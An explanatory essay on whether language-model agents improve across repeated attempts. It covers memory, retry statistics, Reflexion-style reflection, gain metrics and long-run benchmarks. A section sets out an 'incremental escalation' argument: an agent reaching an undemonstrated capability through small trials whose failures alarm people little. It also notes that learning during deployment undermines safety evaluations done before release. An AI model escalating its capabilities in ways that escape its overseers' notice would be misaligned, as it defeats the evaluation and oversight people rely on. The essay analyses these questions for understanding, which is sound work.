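# Whether language-model agents accumulate strategic skill across repeated attempts

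## What would count as an agent accumulating strategic skill?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, takes an action, sees the result and acts again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries out the actions and controls which text the model reads. Coding assistants work this way, as do agents that play games, query databases or run machine-learning experiments. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one playthrough of a strategy game or one attempt to fix a software bug.

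People usually get better at a game by replaying it, but a language-model agent may not, because its weights, the numbers that store its abilities, do not normally change while it works. Researchers study this problem as continual learning, which means improving through a sequence of experiences without losing earlier lessons. Whether agents can do this matters to anyone who wants a useful assistant. It also matters for safety, because developers and government institutes test a model before release and then rely on those results while the model is in use.

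### Weights, context and memory

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A developer may later release a new version trained on user feedback, but the weights don't change between releases. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on them.

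The context, which is the text a model can read when it acts, does change during an episode. It holds the instructions, the transcript so far and any documents the harness has added. Models learn quickly from context, and can often start using an unfamiliar notation after a few examples. But context has a limit. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with a 300-page book. Screenshots fill the space much faster. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens cover about half an hour of computer work, and ten million about six hours.

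An agent loses its context when an episode ends. The *Overhang* essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient can follow a conversation and draw on old knowledge but forms no new memories. Such patients keep diaries, and an agent's harness can similarly save text or files in one episode and place them in the context of a later one. This saved material is the agent's memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory, which works out the directory layout again every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

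An agent can store a lesson in its weights, in external memory or in its context. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) compares the resources these options require. Changing the weights requires the most. External memory is easy to write to and easy for people to inspect, but a stored lesson helps only if the agent retrieves it at the right moment. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, formally defines a learner as a pair, the weights and the state the harness keeps, and learning as a rule that uses experience to update either or both. If the weights stay fixed, all learning has to happen in the harness state.

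Research systems have begun to change their own weights, which normally stay fixed. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model examine its failures on mathematics problems and edit its weights in response. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 unseen problems. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thought the work might come to be seen as a major turning point. Deployed models still run on fixed weights.

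### The incremental escalation argument

Suppose nobody has ever shown an agent how to do some difficult thing, and the agent cannot do it in one attempt. It might still get there by working up to it. The argument for this possibility, incremental escalation, has six premises:

1. The agent can try a small or partial version of the task and observe what happens.
2. The result contains information that would help with a slightly harder version.
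3. Something preserves that information until the next trial.
4. On the next trial the agent sees that the stored lesson applies and acts on it, and so gets further than a fresh copy of the same agent would.
5. The improvements compound. Old lessons keep helping as the task gets harder, and no single step is too large.
6. A failed trial costs little enough, and alarms people little enough, that another can follow.

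If all six hold, the agent can reach a capability that was not demonstrated anywhere in its training or surroundings. Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, cites two learning systems that have done this. AlphaZero, a program that started from random weights, became an expert at board games by playing against itself, and the human species invented language, mathematics and science with no teacher. However, both learn by changing the network that does the thinking, which a deployed language model does not do.

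The most common objection is that agents don't preserve lessons between trials. If every episode begins with the same weights and an empty context, the agent on the fiftieth trial is identical to the one on the first, so no skill accumulates. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (May 2026), call this the standard picture of a frontier model. They argue that it is rapidly going out of date, because commercial products now keep memories across sessions and agents can write files that they read later. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that a fixed model reasoning over a temporary context is not a continual learner, but that external memory can carry written reflections from one trial to the next. The objection therefore depends on how an agent is deployed, and does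 not show that a model with fixed weights is unable to benefit from a record of earlier trials.

This is also why some safety researchers worry about memory. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) expected that agents able to recall past events would plan and learn better, and warned that the same ability could make them more dangerous. Among other measures, it proposed preventing agents from editing their own memories.

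Byrnes has a deeper objection, which applies even to agents that keep perfect notes. Byrnes argues that notes preserve information, while real continual learning builds knowledge, in the form of new ways of thinking about a subject that the learner can then build on. In Byrnes's example, a 15-year-old with any number of scratchpads could not replace the 35-year-old expert that the same person might become. Byrnes also thinks a model could not understand and extend a wholly unfamiliar science from a giant textbook in its context. This casts doubt on the claim that improvements compound. The *Overhang* essay sets out the opposing case by analogy with aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. Large contexts, good retrieval and strong base models might be enough without any change to the weights. But the essay also concedes that learning from context probably recombines ideas the model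 already has.

Neither analogy can settle how much an agent with notes will improve. Byrnes is talking about decades of human growth or millions of training steps, and accepts that learning from context can imitate a small number of weight updates. An agent might therefore improve over ten or twenty trials even if Byrnes is right about much longer runs. Testing this requires an experiment that can distinguish learning from the things that resemble it.

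### Four explanations for a better score

Say an agent fails a task on Monday and completes it on Friday.

An agent that eventually succeeds at a task may simply have had more tries. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same agent can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on another without learning anything. If each attempt is independent and has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even though the chance on the tenth attempt is still 20%. A score that counts only the best attempt will therefore rise with the number of attempts whether or not the agent learns. Comparing the success rate on later attempts with the rate on earlier ones is much more informative.

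The agent may instead have adapted during Friday's episode by running the program, reading the error message and correcting the mistake. This is learning from feedback, but it may not last beyond the session. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind, in which an agent edits a training script, measures the result and keeps or discards the change. The agent's scores can climb steadily within one research problem without the work helping it on the next.

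A third possibility, which the escalation argument depends on, is that the agent carried something over from Monday, such as a note about what went wrong.

Finally, an agent's score may have improved because the developer replaced the model between attempts. A chart of game scores across successive model releases can look like a learning curve even though no agent on it has learned from play. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) made this confusion a central concern of *Continual Learning Bench*, because on ordinary tasks a stronger model that learns nothing can outscore a weaker one that learns.

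Retraining a model on records of its own attempts could be seen as the agent learning or as a new model replacing it. *Continual Learning Exam* counts it as continual learning, since the agent's experience changes the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning and new releases because they are interested in systems that adapt continuously and on their own. In judging whether an agent has accumulated skill, the cause of the improvement is a better guide than the release date. If the agent improved because it was trained on its own attempts, the skill came from experience, even though a developer had to run the training.

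### How to measure the gain

Asawa and colleagues separate learning from existing ability by running the same agent in two ways. A stateless policy chooses its actions from the current task alone. A stateful policy also uses the history, meaning the earlier tasks and how well the agent did on them:

stateless: action = policy(current task)

stateful: action = policy(current task, history)

Gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score on the same tasks. A task that is unusually hard for the agent is hard in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out. A strong model that doesn't use its history scores equally well in both runs, so its gain is zero.

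Raw gains are difficult to compare between tasks, because an agent that already scores 0.95 out of 1 has little left to win. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If an agent scores 0.40 without its history and 0.52 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, the normalized gain is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20, meaning that experience closed a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. If misleading notes lower its score to 0.34, the normalized gain is −0.10. In the benchmark's poker task, the maximum is instead 9.49 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), which is the estimated profit of an expert who knows the opponent's strategy but cannot see the hidden cards.

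The formula has a precedent in physics teaching. In 1998, Richard Hake used a normalized gain to compare courses across about six thousand students, with a test taken before the course as the baseline. Agents allow a cleaner comparison than students do, because researchers can run an identical copy of an agent with its memory switched off.

The measure is unreliable when the stateless score is close to the maximum, because the denominator is then so small that a little random variation produces a large gain or loss. Final scores can also miss learning that makes an agent faster. Qin and colleagues address this by tracking the best solution an agent has found at each moment and averaging its score over the whole time budget. For example, if two agents have 30 minutes each, and one finds a solution worth 0.8 at minute 5 while the other finds one at minute 20, with nothing before that, both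 have a final score of 0.8 but their averages are 0.67 and 0.27.

The tasks matter as much as the formula. Asawa and colleagues require that an agent start well below the maximum score, that the tasks share a hidden regularity the agent could not have learned in general training, and that early tasks give feedback useful in later ones. Even an excellent learner would show little gain across a series of unrelated puzzles.

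### Stability and plasticity

When conditions change, a learner needs both stability, the ability to reuse old lessons, and plasticity, the ability to absorb new ones. These abilities conflict. For example, halfway through the benchmark's 40-question database task, a migration renames a table and adds a column of updated electronics prices but leaves the old price column in place. An agent that trusts its notes completely will keep reading outdated prices, but if it discards them all, it must explore the database again from the beginning.

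Researchers have known for decades that new training can overwrite what a neural network learned earlier. Agents that write to files have less reason to delete anything. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) observes that a file system has no budget that forces the agent to choose what to discard. However, an agent that keeps everything can still apply an outdated lesson.

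Asawa and colleagues split the normalized gain into a stability share and a plasticity share. The stability share comes from the first task of the run and the first task after each change, when the agent has only older experience to use. The plasticity share comes from all the other tasks. Suppose the agent with a gain of 0.20 earned it on the database task, with a stateless score of 0.40 throughout. It scores 0.40 on question 1, where it has no history, and 0.60 on question 21, just after the migration. The stability share is then about 0.008 and the plasticity share about 0.192. The stability share is small mainly because only two of the forty questions count toward it, so its sign is more informative than its size. The plasticity share also covers more than its name suggests, since it includes cases where the agent reuses on question 35 something it learned on question 22.

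### Facts and strategy

An agent can have a large gain without acquiring any new strategic skill. In the database task, a good learner finds out that the table of electronics reviews is named g2_reviews and that the column vrf marks verified purchases. It can then answer a question about verified purchases with one query, while an agent with no history would need two or three more to rediscover the names. The agent has learned something useful, but only the names of a table and a column.

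Several of these works distinguish strategic skill from knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* lists strategy, defined as choosing effective approaches and avoiding recurring pitfalls, separately from earlier data, users' preferences and the rules of a profession. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish factual knowledge, such as a memorised software password, from capabilities such as planning depth. Strategic skill, in this sense, is the ability to choose plans that work well over many steps, under uncertainty or against opponents.

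The border between learning facts and learning strategy is not sharp. In poker, one of the benchmark's opponents is a "calling station", a player who calls every bet and never bluffs or folds. The agent can learn that this player never folds as a plain fact, just as it can learn a column name. The strategic part is getting from that fact to a profitable plan, which is to stop bluffing and bet heavily on strong hands. The agent also has to judge how strong a hand is while some of the cards are still hidden.

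Even then the agent may have learned only how to beat one player. Over the benchmark's 120 hands, it faces a calling station, a loose and aggressive player, the calling station again, and, starting at hand 61, a cautious player it has not met before. Doing well when the calling station returns requires remembering an old opponent, but the cautious player is a harder test. If an agent that has played sixty hands works out the cautious player's habits sooner than a copy whose record starts at hand 61, it has learned something about how to study an opponent that it could not have got from stored facts about the other two players.

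## Does retrying a task teach the agent anything, and does reflecting on failure help?

In the simplest kind of retry, the harness clears the context and restarts the task until the agent succeeds or the budget runs out, so nothing carries over between attempts. In 2023 researchers began adding a written reflection after each failed attempt, hoping the agent would improve from one attempt to the next. To judge whether reflection helps, we first need to know how much retries achieve without it.

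### What retries achieve without learning

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a fixed 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of having solved it at least once is 10% after one attempt, 41% after five and 65% after ten. On a graph, this cumulative rate looks like a learning curve, with fast early progress that levels off, although the agent has learned nothing. The curve cannot fall, even if the agent gets worse, because a solved task stays counted as solved. The success rate at each separate attempt is therefore a better test of learning than the cumulative rate.

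Even this rate can mislead when some tasks are harder than others. If an agent can solve 50 of 100 tasks with probability 0.5 per try and can never solve the other 50, it will solve about 25 on the first try, a rate of 25%. If the harness then retries only the unsolved tasks, 75 remain, of which 25 are solvable. The agent solves about 12.5 of the 75 on the second try, or 17%, and 10% of the remaining tasks on the third. The rate falls because solvable tasks leave the pool, even though the agent is no worse at them. The same effect can hide real learning. If the agent's notes raised its chance on the solvable tasks from 0.5 to 0.7, it would still solve only 23% of the remaining tasks on its second try, less than the 25% it solved on the first. An experimenter can avoid the problem by rerunning every task each time, or by comparing the agent with an identical one that gets the same number of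 retries without notes.

When tasks vary in difficulty, predictions based on the average success rate are also too high. In the example, the 25% average predicts that ten tries will solve 94% of the tasks, but they solve just under 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a similar gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model solves 27% of the problems on an average try, which would give 96% in ten tries if all were equally hard. Calculating from the measured success rate on each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites a software agent that fixed 33% of the bugs in a test set on one try and 49.5% within five fresh tries, compared with the 87% expected if all the bugs were equally hard.

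If p = 0, the formula gives zero for any k, so blind retries cannot help an agent complete a task that is beyond its ability. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time, but a person or program then has to pick it out from roughly 999 failures.

### Recognising a success

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies what happens when the checker makes mistakes. Models wrote short Python programs, which were accepted if they passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests. A much larger set of tests then showed which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and resampling does not lower the chance that a wrong program passes. As a result, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading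 model, even with unlimited tries.

Iyengar gives a formula for this. Let the checker accept a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then produces an accepted, correct answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the agent submits one of the accepted answers at random:

chance of submitting a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

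If p is again 0.1 and the checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers, then a = 0.10 and s = 0.19. Ten tries include a correct answer 65% of the time, but the agent submits a correct answer only 46% of the time. More tries can't raise that above 0.10 / 0.19, or 53%.

In practice the gap can be far wider. Given thousands of tries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 98% of the mathematics problems at least once, but its most common answer is correct for only about 43% of them. Adding more checkers does not necessarily help, because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. On a related set of problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

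Later successes are less trustworthy than early ones. Stroebl and colleagues observed that models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and that accepted programs for the harder tasks that remain are more likely to be wrong. When they set the penalty for a wrong accepted program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even when computing was free. This problem doesn't arise when the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with software that verifies mathematical proofs. A game that reports who won is nearly as reliable.

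### How Reflexion works

Blind retries waste whatever the failed attempts revealed. Reflexion, the method that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced, tries to save some of it in words. It splits the work between three components and a small memory:

1. The actor, a language model with tools, attempts the task and leaves behind a trajectory, the full record of what it saw and did.
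2. The evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, it may be a simple rule, a comparison with the right answer, a language model or a set of unit tests.
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes a short diagnosis and a suggestion for next time.
4. The harness stores this text, keeping only the last one to three reflections, resets the task and places the stored text in the actor's context.

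The loop continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. No weights change at any point.

In one example from ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first trial it searched the drawers, picked up a mug from desk 1, walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp had been on desk 1 and that it should go there first. The second trial took only a few moves. The reflection contains a little planning, but its most useful part is the lamp's location, which helps only because the reset puts everything back in the same place.

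The reported results were impressive for models of that period. The agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within twelve trials, while the agent that only retried stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished 22 percentage points lower. On 100 questions that require searching Wikipedia, reflection raised a GPT-4 agent's accuracy from 39% to 51%. On HumanEval, the Python exercises that Stroebl and colleagues later used, the agent with reflections scored 91%, compared with GPT-4's 80%.

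Reflection did not always help. Accuracy on a second set of Python exercises, MBPP, fell from 80% to 77%. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without reflection. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product matching a request, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent had not improved and its reflections were unhelpful.

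### Which part of Reflexion did the work?

Extra tries alone cannot explain the ALFWorld gap, since the comparison agent also got resets and new trials. The best evidence about the other ingredients comes from an experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems, in which Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the written reflections separately. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems on its own and 60% with tests but no reflection. With reflection but no tests it solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and went on to break it. With both, it solved 68%. On these problems, reflection helped only when the agent had test results to reflect on. But the eight-point gain amounts to four problems out of 50, so the experiment deserves only modest trust.

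The drop on MBPP has a similar explanation. There the model wrote its own unit tests, and 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Each time, the agent stopped early and submitted the faulty program.

For the Wikipedia questions, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. The agent never saw the correct answer, but it learned whether its own was wrong, and the harness retried only the questions the agent got wrong. This is a large advantage, because the agent had no chance to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

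### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared self-correction with and without an answer key. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

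| Model and questions | First answer | Revised with answer key | Revised without key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it, in one case by 34 points. GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a correct mathematics answer to a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. The key also gives away information on multiple-choice questions, because learning that an answer is wrong rules out one of the options.

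Huang and colleagues found two other ways earlier work had overstated self-correction. Some comparisons gave the self-correcting system more responses than the baseline. When several copies of a model debated math problems using nine responses, they scored 83%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88%. Other studies began with a poor prompt and put the missing instructions into the feedback. On a writing task, moving those instructions into the first prompt raised the initial score to 82%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75%.

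These results come from 2023 models. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the step-by-step reasoning of a range of open-weight models and let them continue. The models, including ones not trained to reason at length, often corrected the errors within the same answer. So models can detect errors without outside help. But catching a planted error partway through is probably easier than finding a flaw in a finished argument that the model itself judged convincing.

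Newer tests of reflection have had mixed results. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave eight models an open-ended task, and all of them had higher pass rates after reflection. But in 85% of the reflection attempts, the model made the same kind of mistake again. The figure for reflection also averaged four strategies, including a plain retry, so the rise can't all be credited to reflection. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-correction tends to go with lower accuracy in small models.

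*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve agents through written feedback, attributes the failures of pure self-review to shared blind spots. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge when it answers still lacks it when it reviews the answer. Test results, error messages and search results can supply the missing knowledge, although the model may still misread the cause of an error it correctly sees. A small real-world trial also provides this kind of feedback, so the failures of pure self-review are not strong evidence against incremental escalation.

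### Reflection against the same number of plain retries

Testing whether reflection helps more than retrying alone requires giving both agents the same budget. In September 2026, Bai, Miao and colleagues ran this comparison in *VRL-Bench* with three small current models. Two versions of each agent shared the first trial. If it failed, one version received its reflections and the other started afresh, each with up to six trials in total. The tasks came from WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of short exercises on web pages. The table shows the share of tasks solved within six trials.

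| Model | Tasks | Plain retries | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniWoB | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WebShop | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | MiniWoB | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | WebShop | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | MiniWoB | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | WebShop | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion did better in four of the six settings. Its 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is too large to attribute to chance, and the 2023 agent had shown no progress on that same task. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, however, reflection did slightly worse than starting over. Bai and colleagues describe a shopping task in which the agent's diagnosis kept it on the wrong approach through all six trials, while the agent without notes tried a different product and succeeded on its second trial.

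They also reran two of the original Reflexion experiments with GPT-4o-mini. In 2023, plain retries had not fixed any of the missed Wikipedia questions. In the rerun, plain retries raised the score from 36% to 50% over five trials, and reflection reached 49%. On ALFWorld, the final scores were 76.1% with reflection and 74.6% without, a gap of 1.5 points compared with 22 in the original. Reflection solved 15 tasks that plain retries missed, and plain retries solved 13 that reflection missed. Hiding the reflections from the agent before a random quarter of its later trials produced a higher score, 81.3%, than showing them every time.

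This suggests that committing to one diagnosis is part of the problem. Bai and colleagues therefore asked the model to list several possible explanations of a failure and divide its remaining trials among them. This method beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, though the gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX were small enough to be due to chance.

Reflection can also reduce the number of attempts needed without changing the final result much. *DecompGym* (October 2026) has agents design algorithms that break large optimisation problems into smaller ones. Across 972 pairings of a model with a problem, 119 first attempts failed. One retry with reflection solved 94 of these, against 67 for a retry from scratch. Agents with reflection had solved 963 pairings after three attempts and 970 after ten. Agents retrying from scratch needed ten attempts to reach 963.

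Reflection's early lead is substantial, but some of it may have come from the feedback rather than from diagnosing the failure. The reflecting agents received advice based on a judge's explanation of the failure, while the others restarted from the original task and could repeat an error the judge had already identified. In both pairings that remained unsolved after ten reflections, the final feedback was only that the result missed the target. The benefit also varied between models. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures mostly produced this kind of uninformative feedback, solved 75 of its 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without.

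### When the record of a failure leads to a repeat

An agent may do worse on a retry if the harness leaves the failed attempt in its context. Yang argues that this happens routinely and that harnesses should clear the context before each retry. The evidence is a coding agent that fixed 76.1% of bugs on its first attempt and 81.2% within three, where independent tries would have reached 98.6%. Yang's model reproduces the 81.2% by assuming that the success rate drops to 11.3% after a failure, but Yang calculated that rate from the same 81.2%, so the close fit doesn't support the model. Differences in bug difficulty explain the results equally well. The agent would get nearly the same two scores if it had a 94% chance per try of fixing each of about 81% of the bugs and no chance of fixing the others.

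In *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026), Gumaan measured the effect more directly, using six very small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights. Gumaan set up situations in a simulated office with twelve tools where an agent makes a faulty tool call, such as a contact lookup with a missing argument. Each model scored four possible next calls: the faulty one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the models gave the faulty call 6% of the probability before the failure and 54% after reading the failed call and its error message. If each model had always written its most likely text, it would have repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases.

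To test whether such small models repeat faulty calls because they do not understand error messages, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been recorded. The presence of the call in the context accounted for 83% of the increase in repeated calls, since language models tend to continue patterns they have just read. A more detailed error message made almost no difference, and a message that quoted the faulty call back to the model made a repeat slightly more likely.

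Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 office tasks under different harnesses.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one exactly | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Adds an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
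| Deletes the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| Blocks the model from writing the same call again | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed step, as Yang recommends, was the worst remedy for repetition. The model in this test always chose its most likely next word, so the same context led it back to the same call. With some randomness, it might have done something else after a clean restart. Blocking the exact call nearly ended the repetition but solved no additional tasks, which shows that an agent can stop repeating a mistake without finding out what to do instead. The agent solved more tasks when told not to repeat calls, 14 against 10, but Gumaan could not identify the reason.

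These numbers can't be applied to today's leading agents, because Gumaan tested nothing above 1.7 billion weights and the larger version within each model family repeated itself less. The far more capable models in DecompGym clearly use feedback about a failed attempt. One design point does carry over, which is that a short diagnosis of the kind Reflexion stores can pass on the lesson without the text of the mistake. However, a wrong lesson is risky if an agent keeps it for other tasks.

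### Training a model to write better reflections

So far the model that reflects has been an ordinary language model following a prompt, but training may improve it. *R³L* (2026) trains models to reflect and retry. Its training includes examples of corrections that worked, which helps the models keep the skill. It also tracks how often the retry earns a higher reward than the first attempt, but some retries would beat a poor first attempt by luck alone, so this measure does not isolate the value of the reflection.

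A harder test is whether reflections help with tasks the agent has not yet tried. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (May 2026) point out in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* that a chess player cannot ask an opponent to repeat the same game. In their setup, one model, the actor, attempts tasks, and another, the reflector, writes its instructions. The actor gets one try at each of three or five tasks. The reflector then reads the trajectories and rewrites the instructions, and the actor tries a new batch of the same type. Both models were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and only the reflector was trained.

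During training, the reflector proposed several new sets of instructions, and the actor replayed the previous batch under each. The better the actor did, the more the training reinforced those instructions. So that the reflector could not succeed just by memorising good advice, Shalev and colleagues tested it on types of task not used in training. In ALFWorld, for instance, it trained on tasks such as cleaning or heating an object and putting it somewhere, and the test included cooling an object.

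With three tasks in each batch, the actor succeeded on the cooling tasks 13% of the time with its initial instructions, 42% with the best instructions from an untrained reflector and 49% with the best from a trained one. On tasks that required moving two objects, the figures were 28%, 35% and 43%. The trained reflector did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons across ALFWorld and MiniHack, a set of small grid-based games. In one reflection on the cooling tasks, it wrote that the actor was failing to find the right places and should look for the fridge. That advice applies to a whole type of task, unlike the note about the lamp on desk 1.

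Two features of the design make the reflector look better than it is. Each run produced ten sets of instructions, and the reported score is that of the set that did best on the evaluation tasks. This inflates the score compared with the initial instructions, though it benefits the trained and untrained reflectors alike. Shalev and colleagues also report that performance kept improving over all ten rounds, but their graph shows the best result so far, which cannot fall, just as a cumulative success rate cannot.

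Overall, later instructions were not clearly better than early ones. If all ten sets of instructions were equally good on average, the best set would come from the last six rounds about 60% of the time. It did so in 45% to 55% of the ALFWorld runs and about a third of the MiniHack runs. One ALFWorld reflector did find a quarter of its best instructions in the tenth round, more than the 10% expected by chance. Training taught the reflector to draw a useful lesson from a few attempts, but there is little sign that it then built on earlier lessons.

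The skill sometimes carried over to a different setting. A reflector trained only on MiniHack, with batches of five, beat the untrained model on four of six task types in ALFWorld, including heating tasks, where success rose from 22% to 41%. The version trained with batches of three did worse than the untrained model on all six. Shalev and colleagues suspect that small batches of hard tasks contained too few successes to learn from.

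## How much do agents learn during one long run?

The agents in these retry experiments rarely got more than ten or twelve attempts, but an agent that works on one task for twelve hours can make hundreds. It writes a program, submits it, reads the score, changes something and submits again. Its files stay in place throughout, and when the context fills up, the harness replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. The agent can therefore learn by trial and error within a single episode, even if it remembers nothing from earlier ones.

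### The EdgeBench curve

In July 2026 ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, released *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built for long runs. Its 134 tasks cover science, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task on those with recorded completion times.

Agents can get feedback by running tests, simulators or a proof checker in their own workspace as often as they like. They can also submit their work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score, an error report or comments. Five models attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time. Some models also worked on smaller sets of tasks for 28 or 72 hours. The whole study took about 38,000 hours of agent time. The table gives average scores out of 100.

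| Model | All tasks, 2 hours | All tasks, 12 hours | Games, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 29.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 16.9 |

Every model earned more than two thirds of its final score in the first two hours. Zhu and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, the log-sigmoid, to each model's average:

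S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on a task and S(t) is the best score so far, averaged over tasks. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. For example, a ceiling of 55 points, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a β of 1 give 39.3 points at two hours, 45.8 at four and 51.6 at twelve. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0, 45.7 and 51.3 at those times. On the example curve, another twelve hours would add less than two points.

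The average R² is 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour averages with a typical error of less than a point.

Zhu and colleagues explain the shape by picturing a task as a network of small achievements, each worth some points. An achievement makes its neighbours easier to reach, as when a working program makes debugging possible or a proved lemma shortens a later proof. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has already won. If the network is well connected, the number of links between what the agent has and what it lacks is proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. They also assume that each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required, so that progress depends on the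 logarithm of time. Together these assumptions give

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

and the log-sigmoid is the solution. The account fails if a task has a bottleneck that blocks everything beyond it, or if tasks differ too much in when and how fast agents progress. Zhu and colleagues present it as one mechanism that would produce the curve. They assume the networks and do not observe them.

### Is the rising curve learning?

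The curve's shape is weak evidence for this account, because other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The log-sigmoid's typical error is 0.390 points, and the Weibull curve's is 0.404. The Weibull family includes the curve that blind retries produce when every try has the same chance of success. A best-so-far score, like a cumulative success rate, also rises without any learning.

Zhu and colleagues ran a direct comparison on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased in between and only the best result kept. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, a normalized gain of about 0.11 if the maximum is 100. This rules out luck across repeated attempts as the whole explanation, but the continuous run kept its half-finished work as well as its lessons. It could therefore finish a program that takes five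 hours to write, which a two-hour attempt could not, even if the agent learned little along the way.

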